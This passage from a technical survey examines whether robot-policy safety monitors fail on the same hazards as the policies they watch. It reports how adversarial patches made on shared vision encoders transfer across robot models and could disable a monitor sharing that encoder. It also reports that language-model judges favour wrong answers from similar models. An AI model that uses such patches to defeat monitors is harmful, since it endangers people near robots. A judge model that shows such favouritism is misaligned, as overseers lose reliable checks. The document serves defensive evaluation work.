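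The encoder-based patch disrupted FastWAM, DreamWAM and Motus, three world-action models that produce actions in different ways. This is the clearest evidence that attacking a shared encoder can disrupt different models that use it. But the patch was fragile. Moving it to another corner of the image restored FastWAM's success to between 93.5% and 95%, about the same as with a random patch there. Two patches made on VLAs barely transferred to FastWAM, leaving its success at 75.85% and 76.55%, compared with 81.45% for a random patch.

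Liu and colleagues found that a patch could also transfer between policies with different kinds of encoder. They made a 25-centimetre square patch with full access to FastWAM and placed it beneath the object the robot had to pick up. $\pi_0$'s success rate was 24.25% with the patch there, and between 50% and 77% when they put it elsewhere on the table. The disruption also depended on which object was above the patch. When they moved the patch beneath the second object in two-object tasks, the robot still handled the first object correctly in 87% of the failed episodes.

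In the same tests, $\pi_0$ succeeded 74.5% of the time with a patch made by Lu, Jiang and colleagues' method, which uses only the encoder. This was close to the 76.25% for a random patch. The results suggest that some patches transfer by disrupting an encoder that several models use, while others may exploit something robot policies have in common when they reach for an object, whatever their encoders. A semantic monitor that answers questions about a scene is exposed to the first kind if it shares the robot's encoder, but there is less reason to expect the second kind to affect it.

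### Tests on physical robots

*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) reports the largest physical test, using printed patches made with Xu and colleagues' method. Over 100 trials of each of four tasks, the patches cut $\pi_0$'s average success on a real arm from 68% to 20.3%. Further training against such patches raised it to 48.5%. The published baseline is a scene with no patch, so an unknown part of the drop comes from having any printed square in the scene.

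Lu, Jiang and colleagues report that their patch lowered FastWAM's success on a real SO-101 arm from 92% to 0% over 50 trials per condition. The same patch lowered DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%, which would be direct evidence of transfer on hardware. However, they say in their ethics statement that all the experiments were simulated and that they added the patches by modifying the input images. It is therefore unclear whether a camera recorded a printed patch in these trials.

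The other physical results are mainly qualitative. Lu, Yu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each with a patch made on another model, and the robot failed every time. Liu and colleagues report that their printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but they put the details in a supplement. Pang and colleagues did not test a physical robot. A printed pattern can evidently make a real policy fail, but there is still no evidence that a pattern made on an ancestor model would do so.

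### From a failed task to a missed hazard

A patch would have to mislead both the policy and the monitor to cause a coincident miss. The patch studies measured only the policies' task success, and a failed task may not have endangered anyone, for example if the arm closed its gripper on air or stopped halfway.

As with dim light, the policy's failure rate alone doesn't show how many of its failures the monitor would catch. A patch that makes the policy lower the pan onto a hand might also make the monitor output "clear", or it might disturb the image in a way that triggers the monitor's alarm.

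The more likely outcome may depend on the question given to the monitor. If the question is "Is there a hand under the pan?", weakening the evidence of the hand pushes the answer towards "no", and the robot continues. If the question is whether the whole landing area is visibly bare, the same disturbance might produce a "no" that stops the robot. These patches were designed to make tasks fail in any way, so nothing in their design would push both models towards the same false scene, such as an empty counter.

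A monitor built on unmodified Prismatic-7B would be the most obvious candidate to fail alongside OpenVLA, since the patches in the ancestor study target Prismatic-7B's representation. Pang and colleagues did not test how well that model answers questions about patched images. A monitor with another encoder would be safer, although the evidence for this is the weak transfer of patches from LLaVA and PaliGemma to OpenVLA, which was measured on a policy's motions, not a monitor's answers.

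One cited attack comes closer to affecting both the policy and the safety check. Lu, Jiang and colleagues describe *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) as corrupting a world model's predictions of the future, which planning or safety checks then use. A check that relies on those predictions can inherit the error, just as a monitor can when it receives its scene description from the policy. The attack requires access to the encoder and world model, and Lu, Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the policy and the safety check failed together.

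The joint-failure formula can also understate the risk from an attacker. It averages over the scenes a robot happens to encounter, but an attacker can leave the patch on the cupboard all day. A monitor that misses 5% of the policy's errors in ordinary scenes might miss most of them with the patch in view.

### When a patch gives itself away

A patch could also make an alarm more likely. Because it is a visible block of unusual colours, a monitor might flag it even if it can't identify the hand. A detector of unfamiliar activations, such as VLA-FAIL, might also respond to it. Lu, Jiang and colleagues measured a nearly constant change across scenes, which a detector might learn easily.

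Pang and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the image vectors move too far from their clean values, or when an independent object detector disagrees with the policy's model about the scene. They didn't test either idea. A robot in use has no clean copy of the current frame, so the first check would need an earlier frame or a record of normal values. Another possible check is to compare the image with the arm's joint positions.

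Any such alarm might also stop the robot for a patterned tea towel. Some of those stops could still be worthwhile, since even a plain grey square placed at random positions lowered OpenVLA's success by 20 points.

Xu and colleagues' defence trains the visual encoder to produce similar vectors with and without a patch. If developers apply it to the policy's copy of an encoder but not the monitor's, a patch that no longer disrupts the policy might still disable the monitor. They would need to test the protected policy and the monitor separately, because the robot could still perform its task normally after the monitor had stopped working.

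## How can shared misperception be measured?

None of the studies of lighting, unfamiliar objects or patches counted how often a policy and its monitor failed on the same hazard. Counting this requires a *paired test*, in which engineers run both models on the same hazardous scenes and record both results for each scene.

### Counting errors scene by scene

In the kitchen, each test scene would have a hazard where the pan is due to land. The engineers would save the camera frame from the last moment when a stop could prevent contact, and count any later alarm as a miss. They would record the monitor's alarms without letting them stop the robot, since a stop would hide what the policy was about to do. Because the robot could then hit the hazard, the tests would have to use a simulator or a foam hand.

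Suppose they test 1,000 scenes. The policy misperceives the hazard in 40, the monitor misses it in 60, and both fail in 24.

| | Monitor misses | Monitor raises alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy misperceives | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Policy perceives | 36 | 924 | 960 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, the policy and the monitor would both miss the hazard in about $40 \times 60 / 1{,}000 = 2.4$ scenes, a tenth of the actual 24. The monitor misses 24 of the 40 hazards that the policy misses, a conditional miss rate of 60%, but only 36 of the 960 that the policy perceives, or 3.75%.

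Researchers often summarise such a table with Cohen's kappa, as *Beyond accuracy* (2020) did to compare the errors of people and image classifiers. The models agree on a scene if both are right or both are wrong, which happens here in 94.8% of scenes. Independent models with the same error rates would agree in 90.48%. Kappa is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.948 - 0.9048}{1 - 0.9048} \approx 0.45.$$

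Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa by imagining that one model copies the other's result, right or wrong, with some probability and otherwise errs independently. If the two models' error rates are equal, kappa is the copying probability. Here the error rates differ, and the formula for unequal rates gives a copying probability of 56%, which is also the difference between the monitor's two miss rates, 60% and 3.75%. Neither model really copies the other, but a copying probability is easier to picture than kappa.

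For safety, the conditional miss rate is more useful than either number because it measures how often the monitor misses a hazard that the robot has also missed. It should be reported with the false-alarm rate on matching scenes without hazards, because a monitor that always raised an alarm would have a conditional miss rate of zero.

### Working out what the policy perceived

The monitor's errors are easy to record because its output is an answer to a question, but the robot's policy outputs only motion, and a dangerous motion doesn't prove that the policy misperceived the scene.

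Engineers can start with matched scenes, as *HazardArena* does for safe and unsafe tasks. They can give the policy the same frame with and without a hand in it, keeping the instruction, joint positions and random numbers fixed. If the planned motion changes, some information about the hand has reached the policy's output. If it doesn't, the policy may not have represented the hand, or may have represented it without using it to plan the motion.

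The robot's motion can also change for reasons that have little to do with hands. *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that completed its task with an irrelevant object in one position and failed with the same object in another. The harmful positions formed small, connected regions of the workspace. The kitchen test should therefore include a control object, such as a folded cloth of the hand's size and brightness, and place both the hand and the control object at many points on the counter.

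A probe can help show whether the policy failed to represent a hand or represented it but did not act on it. But the probe's own mistakes distort the table. Suppose it wrongly reports no hand in 2% of the 960 scenes that the policy perceives correctly. That adds about 19 false errors to the 40 real ones. If the monitor misses the hand in 3.75% of those 19 scenes, its measured miss rate when the policy errs falls from 60% to about 42%, which makes it look safer than it is. If the probe's mistakes were concentrated in dark scenes, where the monitor also misses more hands, they would lower the rate less or even raise it. Few test sets contain many hands under pans, so it helps that Veikherman and colleagues' probe outperformed alternatives when training data was scarce.

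Engineers can also change the instruction so that the correct action depends on what the policy perceives. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) tests a policy's understanding of words this way, with made-up words as a control. It counts one of two bowls as chosen if the gripper comes within 10 cm of it, even if the robot then fails to finish the task. In the kitchen, engineers could place a foam hand on the left or right and tell the robot to move towards it. If the arm reliably chose the correct side, the policy must have located the hand.

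Failure would be less informative because the policy may never have learned to approach a hand. Success could also mislead, since naming the hand may make the policy represent it better than it would while putting down a pan.

Some scenes will remain ambiguous after all three tests, so engineers can calculate the conditional miss rate with and without those scenes. If they only want to know how well the monitor protects people, they can count every hazardous motion, whatever its cause. They need to isolate misperceptions only if they want to find out whether the encoder is responsible.

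### Replacing the monitor's encoder

Suppose the engineers now give the monitor a different encoder and repeat the test. The monitor still misses 60 hazards, but only 9 of them are among the policy's 40 errors. The conditional miss rate falls to 22.5% and kappa to about 0.14. Testing the monitor alone would show no improvement, because both versions catch 94% of hazards.

The fall from 24 to 9 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the two versions missed entirely different scenes, equally good monitors would produce a split this uneven only about 1.4% of the time. But the engineers have to hold several other things fixed before attributing the drop to the encoder.

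- **Accuracy.** A monitor that misses fewer hazards overall will usually miss fewer of the policy's errors too. The two versions should have similar miss rates and false-alarm rates.
- **Camera.** A sharper image or another viewpoint could reveal the hand to either encoder.
- **Prompt.** A question about hands may succeed where a question about safety fails.
- **Training data.** If only the new version trained on shaded hands, those examples could explain the improvement.

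Differences in the rest of the monitor also matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers if they had the same developer, the same base architecture or similar sizes, or if they were more accurate. Replacing an entire VLM could change all of these factors at once.

The amount of fine-tuning can matter more than the choice of encoder. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) swapped a policy's vision encoder while keeping its language encoder, fusion layers and action head fixed. Fine-tuning one encoder raised task success from 32.6% to 55.6%. All the fine-tuned encoders, including those of PaliGemma 2 and Qwen3-VL 2B, fell between 51.8% and 55.6%. Comparing a frozen encoder with a different, fine-tuned one would therefore mix the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of the encoder.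 The study measured task success, so it doesn't show whether the policies failed in the same episodes.

Replacing the encoder requires retraining its connection to the language model. To measure the effect of that retraining, engineers should also retrain the original monitor from a new random seed. This may barely change its errors. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) compared five copies of a policy trained from different seeds on a candy-picking task. When the policy failed in familiar conditions, the copies tended to choose the same wrong action, so disagreement between them detected failures with an AUROC of only 0.525.

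These controls would not rule out the possibility that the new encoder is better in the scenes where this policy fails, such as dark ones, and worse elsewhere. To test this, the engineers could build a second policy on the new encoder and run both monitors with both policies. The conditional miss rates below are invented.

| | Monitor with encoder A | Monitor with encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with encoder A | 60% | 22.5% |
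| Policy with encoder B, if sharing causes the misses | 25% | 55% |
| Policy with encoder B, if B is better in hard scenes | 60% | 22.5% |

If sharing is the cause, each monitor does worse with the policy that has its own encoder.

### How many scenes the test needs

Only the policy's errors count towards the conditional miss rate, so a careful policy makes the test expensive. Suppose the engineers want to show that the rate is below 5%. If it were exactly 5%, the monitor would catch all of $n$ independent policy errors with probability $0.95^n$. For 95% confidence, this has to be no more than 5%:

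$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4.$$

The monitor therefore has to catch 59 policy errors without a miss. If the policy errs once per 100 hazardous scenes, finding 59 errors takes about 5,900 scenes. If the monitor misses one, the test needs 93 errors, or about 9,300 scenes. Showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of policy errors takes 299 errors without a miss, or about 29,900 scenes.

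Even a good monitor, with a true conditional miss rate of 1%, would fail the test about 45% of the time, because passing requires catching all 59 errors. The errors must also come from independent scenes, so 59 frames from one approach to one hand don't count as 59 errors.

Engineers can save time by running the policy first and giving the monitor only the scenes the policy gets wrong, plus safe scenes to check for false alarms. They can also choose difficult scenes, such as dark kitchens, where the policy errs more often. If it errs in one scene out of ten, 590 scenes would be enough. But a result from dark kitchens applies only there, and the engineers would have to weight it by the share of the policy's errors that occur in dark kitchens in normal use.

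Kappa needs a large sample too. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials, with model accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. When accuracy is nearly perfect, one of the models may make no errors in a small sample, and kappa is then zero whatever the other model does. The kitchen models, at 96% and 94% accuracy, are above the recommended range. Even with 1,000 scenes, the 95% interval around the kappa of 0.45 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.6.

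To find such an interval, Klein and colleagues repeatedly resample the tested scenes with replacement and recalculate kappa each time. Each draw must keep both models' results for a scene together. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) warns that some methods give intervals that are narrow but wrong.

Tests on physical robots are usually much smaller. In a stove task from Ahmed and colleagues, the best monitor they had chosen in advance caught 8 of 11 task failures. Its miss rate was therefore 27%, but with so few failures the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 61%. Their published interval for the monitor's AUROC of 0.84 is also wide, from 0.64 to 1.00.

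### Overlapping errors in object detectors

*N-version object detection* applies multi-version programming to vision. Several detectors, or one detector with several cameras, process images of a scene, and a rule combines their results. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) introduced two measures of how much the errors overlap.

For an image $x$, let $E_1(x)$ and $E_2(x)$ be the objects that each detector gets wrong, either by missing them or by detecting something that isn't there. Let $O(x)$ be all the objects involved, real or falsely detected. *Coverage* is

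$$1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\frac{|E_1(x)\cap E_2(x)|}{|O(x)|},$$

where $S$ is the set of images. It is the average share of objects that at least one detector gets right. *Certainty* replaces the intersection with the union, which gives the share that both get right. If both detectors find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, coverage is two thirds and certainty is one third. Older measures that count whole images would give zero for both, because neither detector got the entire image right.

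Nagao and Machida tested the measures on images from a driving simulator, with 2,000 images per camera. A single detector had coverage of 0.806. Adding four cameras raised this to 0.903, and adding four different detectors on the original camera raised it to 0.956. The comparison was biased towards the extra detectors, because the researchers judged every camera by the objects visible from the central one.

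Nagao and Machida then tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors. The pair of FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage, and the three pairs within the YOLO family had low coverage, between 0.845 and 0.855. They conclude that similar architectures make similar errors. But the lowest coverage, 0.842, came from SSD and YOLOv5n, which belong to different families. Coverage also falls when detectors make more errors, even if those errors are independent.

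The share of cases that both detectors get wrong and the share that at least one gets wrong together allow a partial correction for errors that coincide by chance. These two shares add up to the sum of the detectors' individual error rates. For a given sum, independent errors would coincide most often if the two rates were equal, so assuming equal rates gives the most overlap that independence could predict.

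| Pair | Coverage | Both wrong | Most that independence predicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 0.929 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 1.8 |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 0.913 | 8.7% | 2.8% | 3.0 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 14.5% | 3.6% | 4.1 |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 0.842 | 15.8% | 5.2% | 3.0 |

The YOLO pair has about the same total error as the pair of FCOS and SSD but twice as many joint errors, which supports Nagao and Machida's conclusion. RetinaNet and FCOS, which use the same backbone design, have high coverage partly because they make few errors, but those errors coincide at least three times as often as they would if they were independent. Some of the overlap in every pair probably comes from objects that are hard for any detector.

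These measures would need changes before they could assess a robot's monitor. A policy doesn't produce a list of objects, and the formula gives a missed hand the same weight as a falsely detected bowl. Coverage can also be high when a monitor misses many of the policy's errors. If each kitchen scene counted as one object, coverage would be 97.6% for the original monitor, which misses 60% of the policy's errors, and 99.1% for the monitor with the new encoder, which misses 22.5%.

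### Similar mistakes in language models

Coverage and kappa measure whether two models are both wrong, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure that accounts for which answers the models give. For each multiple-choice question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products.

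Suppose a hand is under the pan, and the policy's probabilities for a hand, a cloth and bare counter, estimated with a probe, are 10%, 10% and 80%. If the monitor's probabilities are 10%, 20% and 70%, the two models' agreement is $0.01 + 0.02 + 0.56 = 0.59$. If the monitor's probabilities are instead 10%, 70% and 20%, agreement falls to 0.24, although both models are still wrong.

CAPA averages this agreement over all questions and corrects it for chance with the same formula as kappa. If each question has $m$ options and the models give the right one average probabilities $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, chance agreement is

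$$\bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}.$$

CAPA assumes that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. With only two options and no confidence scores, CAPA equals kappa, so it would add little for a monitor that only answers yes or no.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study nine language models as they judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

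A language model judge that accepts a similar model's wrong answer is like a monitor that approves the policy's dangerous motion. Among 130 language models, the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. If vision models follow the same pattern, a stronger monitor from another company might be less independent of the robot's policy than engineers expect.

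However, the study used text questions and shows only a correlation. Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. The encoder swap has the same problem, so the two monitors need matching accuracy.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run a robot policy with two otherwise matched monitors, one that shares the policy's encoder and one that doesn't. The usual standards for testing monitors don't require this comparison. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveys about 150 systems that judge robot behaviour and proposes nine metrics for validating them. These include separate counts of false positives and false negatives, but no measure of the overlap between a system's errors and the policy's.

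*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor built on a frozen DINOv2 encoder with several policies, including OpenVLA, which contains a fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder, and $\pi_0$, which doesn't. The part of the monitor that assesses only the current image had a balanced accuracy of 74% on OpenVLA and 84% on $\pi_0$. The shared encoder may not explain this difference, because the simpler version of SAFE, which uses each policy's own activations, also did worse on OpenVLA (69%) than on $\pi_0$ (87%). The policies also had different success rates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing an encoder.

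Sobolewski and colleagues compared their SigLIP-based network with a variant that reads the policy's internal features. This is closer to the comparison needed, but they tested how well each version attributed failures to conditions such as blur, not how often each version missed a hazard.

Some of the evidence could come from past experiments. Goel and colleagues urge developers to publish results for each question as well as average scores. If robotics researchers similarly released the camera frames, the policy's actions and the monitor's outputs for each trial, others could run new monitors on the same frames and fill in the two-by-two table without using a robot.

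## What would give the monitor a more independent view?

An engineer choosing a monitor today can't look up how often it would miss a particular policy's errors, but can list the faults that would reach both models and look for a monitor that avoids some of them. The options are another encoder on the same image, another camera, another kind of sensor, and checks that don't involve recognising anything in the scene.

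*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) offers a way to compare such options. It studies groups of software agents that vote on risky changes to computer systems, such as shutting down a copy of a database. Its measure is the smallest number of separate faults that could affect enough voters to approve a harmful change. If a change needs three approvals out of five, and three of the voters rely on the same outdated data feed, the count is one. Using a different model for each of those three voters doesn't raise the count, because they still share the feed.

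The kitchen robot is like a vote that has to be unanimous, because the pan comes down on the hand only if the policy moves and the monitor raises no alarm. If both models read the same camera image, a smear on the lens reaches both, so the smallest number of faults that can reach both models is one. He and Yu's results are proofs and simulations, and a fault that reaches both models won't always defeat both. The count also depends on which faults the engineers listed. Learning later that the two encoders have a common ancestor can lower the count but never raise it.

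### Another encoder on the same image

If the monitor used an encoder unrelated to the robot's, it would not inherit the same blind spot, so it might represent the shaded hand. A different encoder would not help when the pan hides the hand, when glare washes it out, or when the scene is hard for any encoder.

Giving the monitor its own encoder requires no new sensor, but the monitor can no longer reuse the policy's activations and needs memory and processing time for the encoder. A separate VLM also responds much more slowly than a probe.

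A different encoder also doesn't necessarily reduce false stops. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested three novelty detectors on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. Each detector compared vectors for the current scene with vectors from successful trials, using either the policy's own encoder, CLIP or a ResNet, an older type of image network. When the researchers changed the box's dimensions, the policy still succeeded in 41% of trials, but all three detectors raised a false alarm in every successful trial.

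### Another camera

A second camera guards against faults that affect only the first, such as a blocked view, a dirty lens or a frozen feed. A camera low on the opposite wall could show the space under the pan. But if the monitor processes that image with the policy's encoder, it can still make the same mistakes as the policy. The cupboard's shadow is present in both views, so an encoder that confuses shaded skin with shaded counter may do so in both. The new angle could still help if it shows the hand in outline against a bright wall. In Nagao and Machida's tests, extra cameras helped an object detector, though less than extra detectors did.

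A second camera costs little to buy but takes work to install. Someone has to measure its position precisely enough to map its images to the robot's coordinates, and measure it again if anyone knocks the camera. It also needs a reliable connection and timestamps. If the connection drops or a person stands in front of the camera, the robot should stop, which adds stops unrelated to hazards. A household may object to a camera that watches the whole kitchen.

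On 22 June 2026, NVIDIA announced Halos for Robotics, a commercial system that combines a computer module, safety software and open-source reference designs (NVIDIA, 2026). One of these designs, the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, connects robots to cameras fixed around a site. NVIDIA argues that walls, moving people and the robot's own load can block its onboard sensors, and a hot pan is one such load.

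NVIDIA's main example, described in *Robotics Safety*, is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. External cameras watch the inside of the trailer and the docking area, and raise an alert if something blocks their view. The forklift works at full speed while no worker is in the area and switches to its safety functions when someone enters.

That arrangement increases throughput, but it makes a missed person more dangerous. A robot without external cameras might move slowly everywhere because it can't rule out a person around the corner. With the cameras, a missed detection lets it move at full speed, and doubling its speed quadruples its kinetic energy.

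Futurum Group's *How NVIDIA is Building a Critical Safety Layer for Physical AI* describes an AI monitor that passes safety events to a decision-making program on a separate part of the chip. NVIDIA describes that part as physically isolated, with its own power and clocks. The isolation should keep the program's stopping logic running if the main processor crashes, but it doesn't help if the AI monitor fails to detect a person, because the program then has no event to act on. External cameras also wouldn't remove a shared blind spot if the AI monitor's encoder and the robot's policy were derived from the same foundation model.

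All of this is the company's account. Outside bodies have reviewed parts of the system for design and readiness for certification. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reports that the certification company TÜV Rheinland is inspecting the computer module, software and sensor link, and that TÜV SÜD has certified the core software to ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles. TÜV Rheinland also inspected the concept for the forklift, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's own laboratory reviews customers' systems before certification. But no independent measurement of how often the cameras miss a person or stop a robot needlessly appears to be public, so engineers can't yet estimate a conditional miss rate for a robot that uses these cameras.

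### Another kind of sensor

A depth sensor measures the distance to each point in view. Many of these sensors emit their own infrared light, so the cupboard's shadow doesn't affect them. Lidar, which scans with a laser, doesn't depend on the room's lighting either.

The control software can use these distances without recognising any object. It stores the height of the bare counter and compares each new measurement with it. Suppose a hand raises the surface by 25 millimetres, the sensor is usually accurate to within 5, and the pan may not come down on anything more than 10 millimetres high. The robot then stops above the hand. This check would work the same way even if the policy's encoder could not detect shaded hands at all.

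The rule can also be wrong. It would stop the robot above a 15-millimetre trivet, where a hot pan belongs, and let it put the pan on a drone battery 8 millimetres thick. If the depth sensor is next to the camera, the pan blocks both. Dark or absorbent surfaces may return too little light for a reading, and the software should treat a missing reading as an obstacle, which means more false stops over a black worktop. With 30 measurements a second, the delay is small, since an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels less than a centimetre between measurements.

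A heat-sensing camera could add a different kind of evidence, since a hand is normally warmer than the counter. But heat from the pan may hide the hand just before contact.

Some faults affect several kinds of sensor at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and *synergistic* faults, in which several causes interact. In its taxonomy, rain, ice, airborne dust and dirt on a protective window can degrade all three sensors. Fog scatters visible and laser light, so it affects cameras and lidar, but it affects radar much less. However, reflective surroundings can cause radar to detect objects that aren't there.

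That research covered road vehicles, but kitchens have similar conditions. Steam would scatter light much as fog does, and a film of grease is like dirt on a window. Steam is a particular concern because the hot pan may produce it, and it could degrade both the camera image and the depth reading just when the monitor needs them.

Timing errors can also make an otherwise working sensor inaccurate. If a depth reading arrives 200 milliseconds late while the arm is moving at 25 centimetres a second, the pan will have moved 5 centimetres from the position in the reading.

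Engineers often feed several sensors into one network, which learns to rely less on a degraded sensor. Possenti and colleagues point out that this can hide a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. A monitor built this way may also override a correct depth reading if it has learned in training that the colour image is usually right. Letting the depth check stop the robot by itself keeps the two sources separate but causes more false stops.

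The table applies He and Yu's counting method to the example of the hand on the counter. "Yes" means the fault alone could still defeat both the policy and the monitor.

| Fault | Another encoder, same image | Another camera, same encoder | Depth check from another position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder can't distinguish a shaded hand from the counter | No | Yes | No |
| The pan blocks the robot's camera | Yes | No, if the second camera shows the space below | No, if the sensor measures the space below |
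| The kitchen lights fail | Yes | Yes | No, if the sensor emits its own light |
| Steam surrounds the pan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The object is dangerous but flat | Yes, if neither model recognises it | Yes, if the encoder confuses it with a safe object | Yes |

Engineers could test the "yes" entries by adding the same fault to every recording before running a paired test. Possenti and colleagues have published a toolkit with 94 routines that simulate faults in camera, lidar and radar recordings at four levels of severity. The routines were made for driving data, so engineers would need to write a new one to simulate steam over a hot pan.

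### Touch and force limits

Touch and force sensors work in the dark, in steam and behind a pan. The arm can measure the force on its wrist and stop when that force exceeds a limit, whatever the camera shows. This can prevent a crushed hand but not a burn, because a hot pan burns skin even at a light touch.

A force limit also can't distinguish a toy from a knife. Suppose the arm stops at 20 newtons. If it is pressing the flat side of a toy with an area of 4 square centimetres against someone's skin, the pressure is

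$$\frac{20\ \text{N}}{4\ \text{cm}^2} = 5\ \text{N/cm}^2.$$

If a robot presses with a force of 20 newtons through one centimetre of a blade's edge, and the edge is a tenth of a millimetre wide, the contact area is 0.01 square centimetres and the pressure is 2,000 newtons per square centimetre. The force sensor in the robot's wrist would also measure 20 newtons if the same force were spread over a larger area. A depth sensor has a similar problem, since a plastic toy knife and a steel one can have the same shape. To set a suitable limit, some part of the system has to identify what the robot is holding.

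The arm also has to move slowly for the limit to be effective. If it takes 50 milliseconds to stop after contact, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels up to 12.5 millimetres further into the hand, compared with up to 1 millimetre at 2 centimetres a second. Covering the last 5 centimetres at the lower speed takes 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2, which slows every placement, including the great majority where the counter is empty.

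### Monitoring the motion alone

Software can also check the policy's commands for problems before they reach the motors. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) tested several such checks on 450 simulated episodes. One measured *direction reversals*, the share of commands that reverse a joint's motion. Another counted commands that exceeded a speed limit, and a third measured *jerk*, which is high when acceleration changes abruptly. The table gives each check's AUROC for predicting task failure, calculated on a subset of 100 episodes for each of the first two policies and 50 for the third.

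| Policy and task | Direction reversals | Jerk | Speed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-BeT, pushing a block | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Diffusion Policy, pushing a block | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| ACT, passing a cube between two arms | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Direction reversals were the only consistently good predictor of failure. A policy that keeps changing direction is probably making no progress. Checking for speed violations, which Gupta calls the most common safety check in deployment code, predicted failure at near or below chance for two of the policies. For Diffusion Policy, successful episodes tended to contain slightly more violations than failed ones, because success involved larger and more confident movements.

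These checks take about 13 microseconds and no extra hardware. They also need no access to the model, which makes them attractive for a robot with a closed policy. But Gupta calculated each measure over a whole episode, so some of the signal may have come from a robot moving back and forth after it had failed. The results don't show how early a warning would come. Gupta also uses "VLA" broadly in the title, but didn't test OpenVLA or $\pi_0$ and says the findings are unverified for policies of those types.

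A motion check can't detect the kitchen robot's error. The policy produces the same vectors with and without the hand, so it also produces the same commands. The robot lowers the pan smoothly, at normal speed and without reversals, in both cases. Gupta similarly argues that no monitor of motion alone can detect when a policy moves correctly towards the wrong target. The ACT policy failed in 38% of its episodes, and Gupta attributes the failures to wrong actions that looked physically valid.

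Speed limits are still useful because they can reduce the harm from a failure even when they don't help detect it. Gupta also ran the policies with software that kept their commands within set limits. Success rates changed from 58% to 57% for Diffusion Policy, from 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT and from 62% to 56% for ACT. None of these differences was statistically significant, but 50 episodes per condition is too few to rule out a real loss for ACT.

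### Pairing a motion check with a VLM

Agia and colleagues combined the two approaches in a monitor called Sentinel. Its motion check uses the overlap between a policy's successive plans, as VLA-FAIL's does. But a policy that could go left or right around an obstacle may sample one route now and the other a moment later without being in trouble. Sentinel therefore draws a batch of plans each time and compares the two distributions. If the policy replans every $k$ steps, the score after $j$ replans is

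$$\eta = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big),$$

where $\bar\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the earlier and later distributions over the same future actions, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The sum picks up a policy that is slightly inconsistent throughout as well as one that suddenly changes its plan. The alarm threshold comes from 10 to 50 successful trials.

The second half of Sentinel is a VLM, mainly GPT-4o in these 2024 tests. It receives the task, the time elapsed, the time limit and a video of the trial so far, and outputs whether the robot is failing. It is meant to catch failures in which the robot confidently does the wrong thing or stalls.

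On a real robot that pushed a chair, the researchers tested ten successful and ten failed trials.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion check | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| VLM | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

The motion check caught the one failure that the VLM missed. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the two have different blind spots, because the motion check missed only two failures and would have caught a randomly chosen one 80% of the time.

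The simulated tests are more informative. When the robot stalled or drifted steadily off course, the motion check caught only 44% of failures. The combination caught 93% but raised the false-alarm rate by seven percentage points. On erratic failures in the box task, the VLM caught 77%, the motion check 99%, and the combination all of them. But the combination also raised false alarms on 13% of successful trials, compared with 6% for the motion check and 9% for the VLM. Because either check can stop the robot, the combination produces most of the false alarms that each would produce alone.

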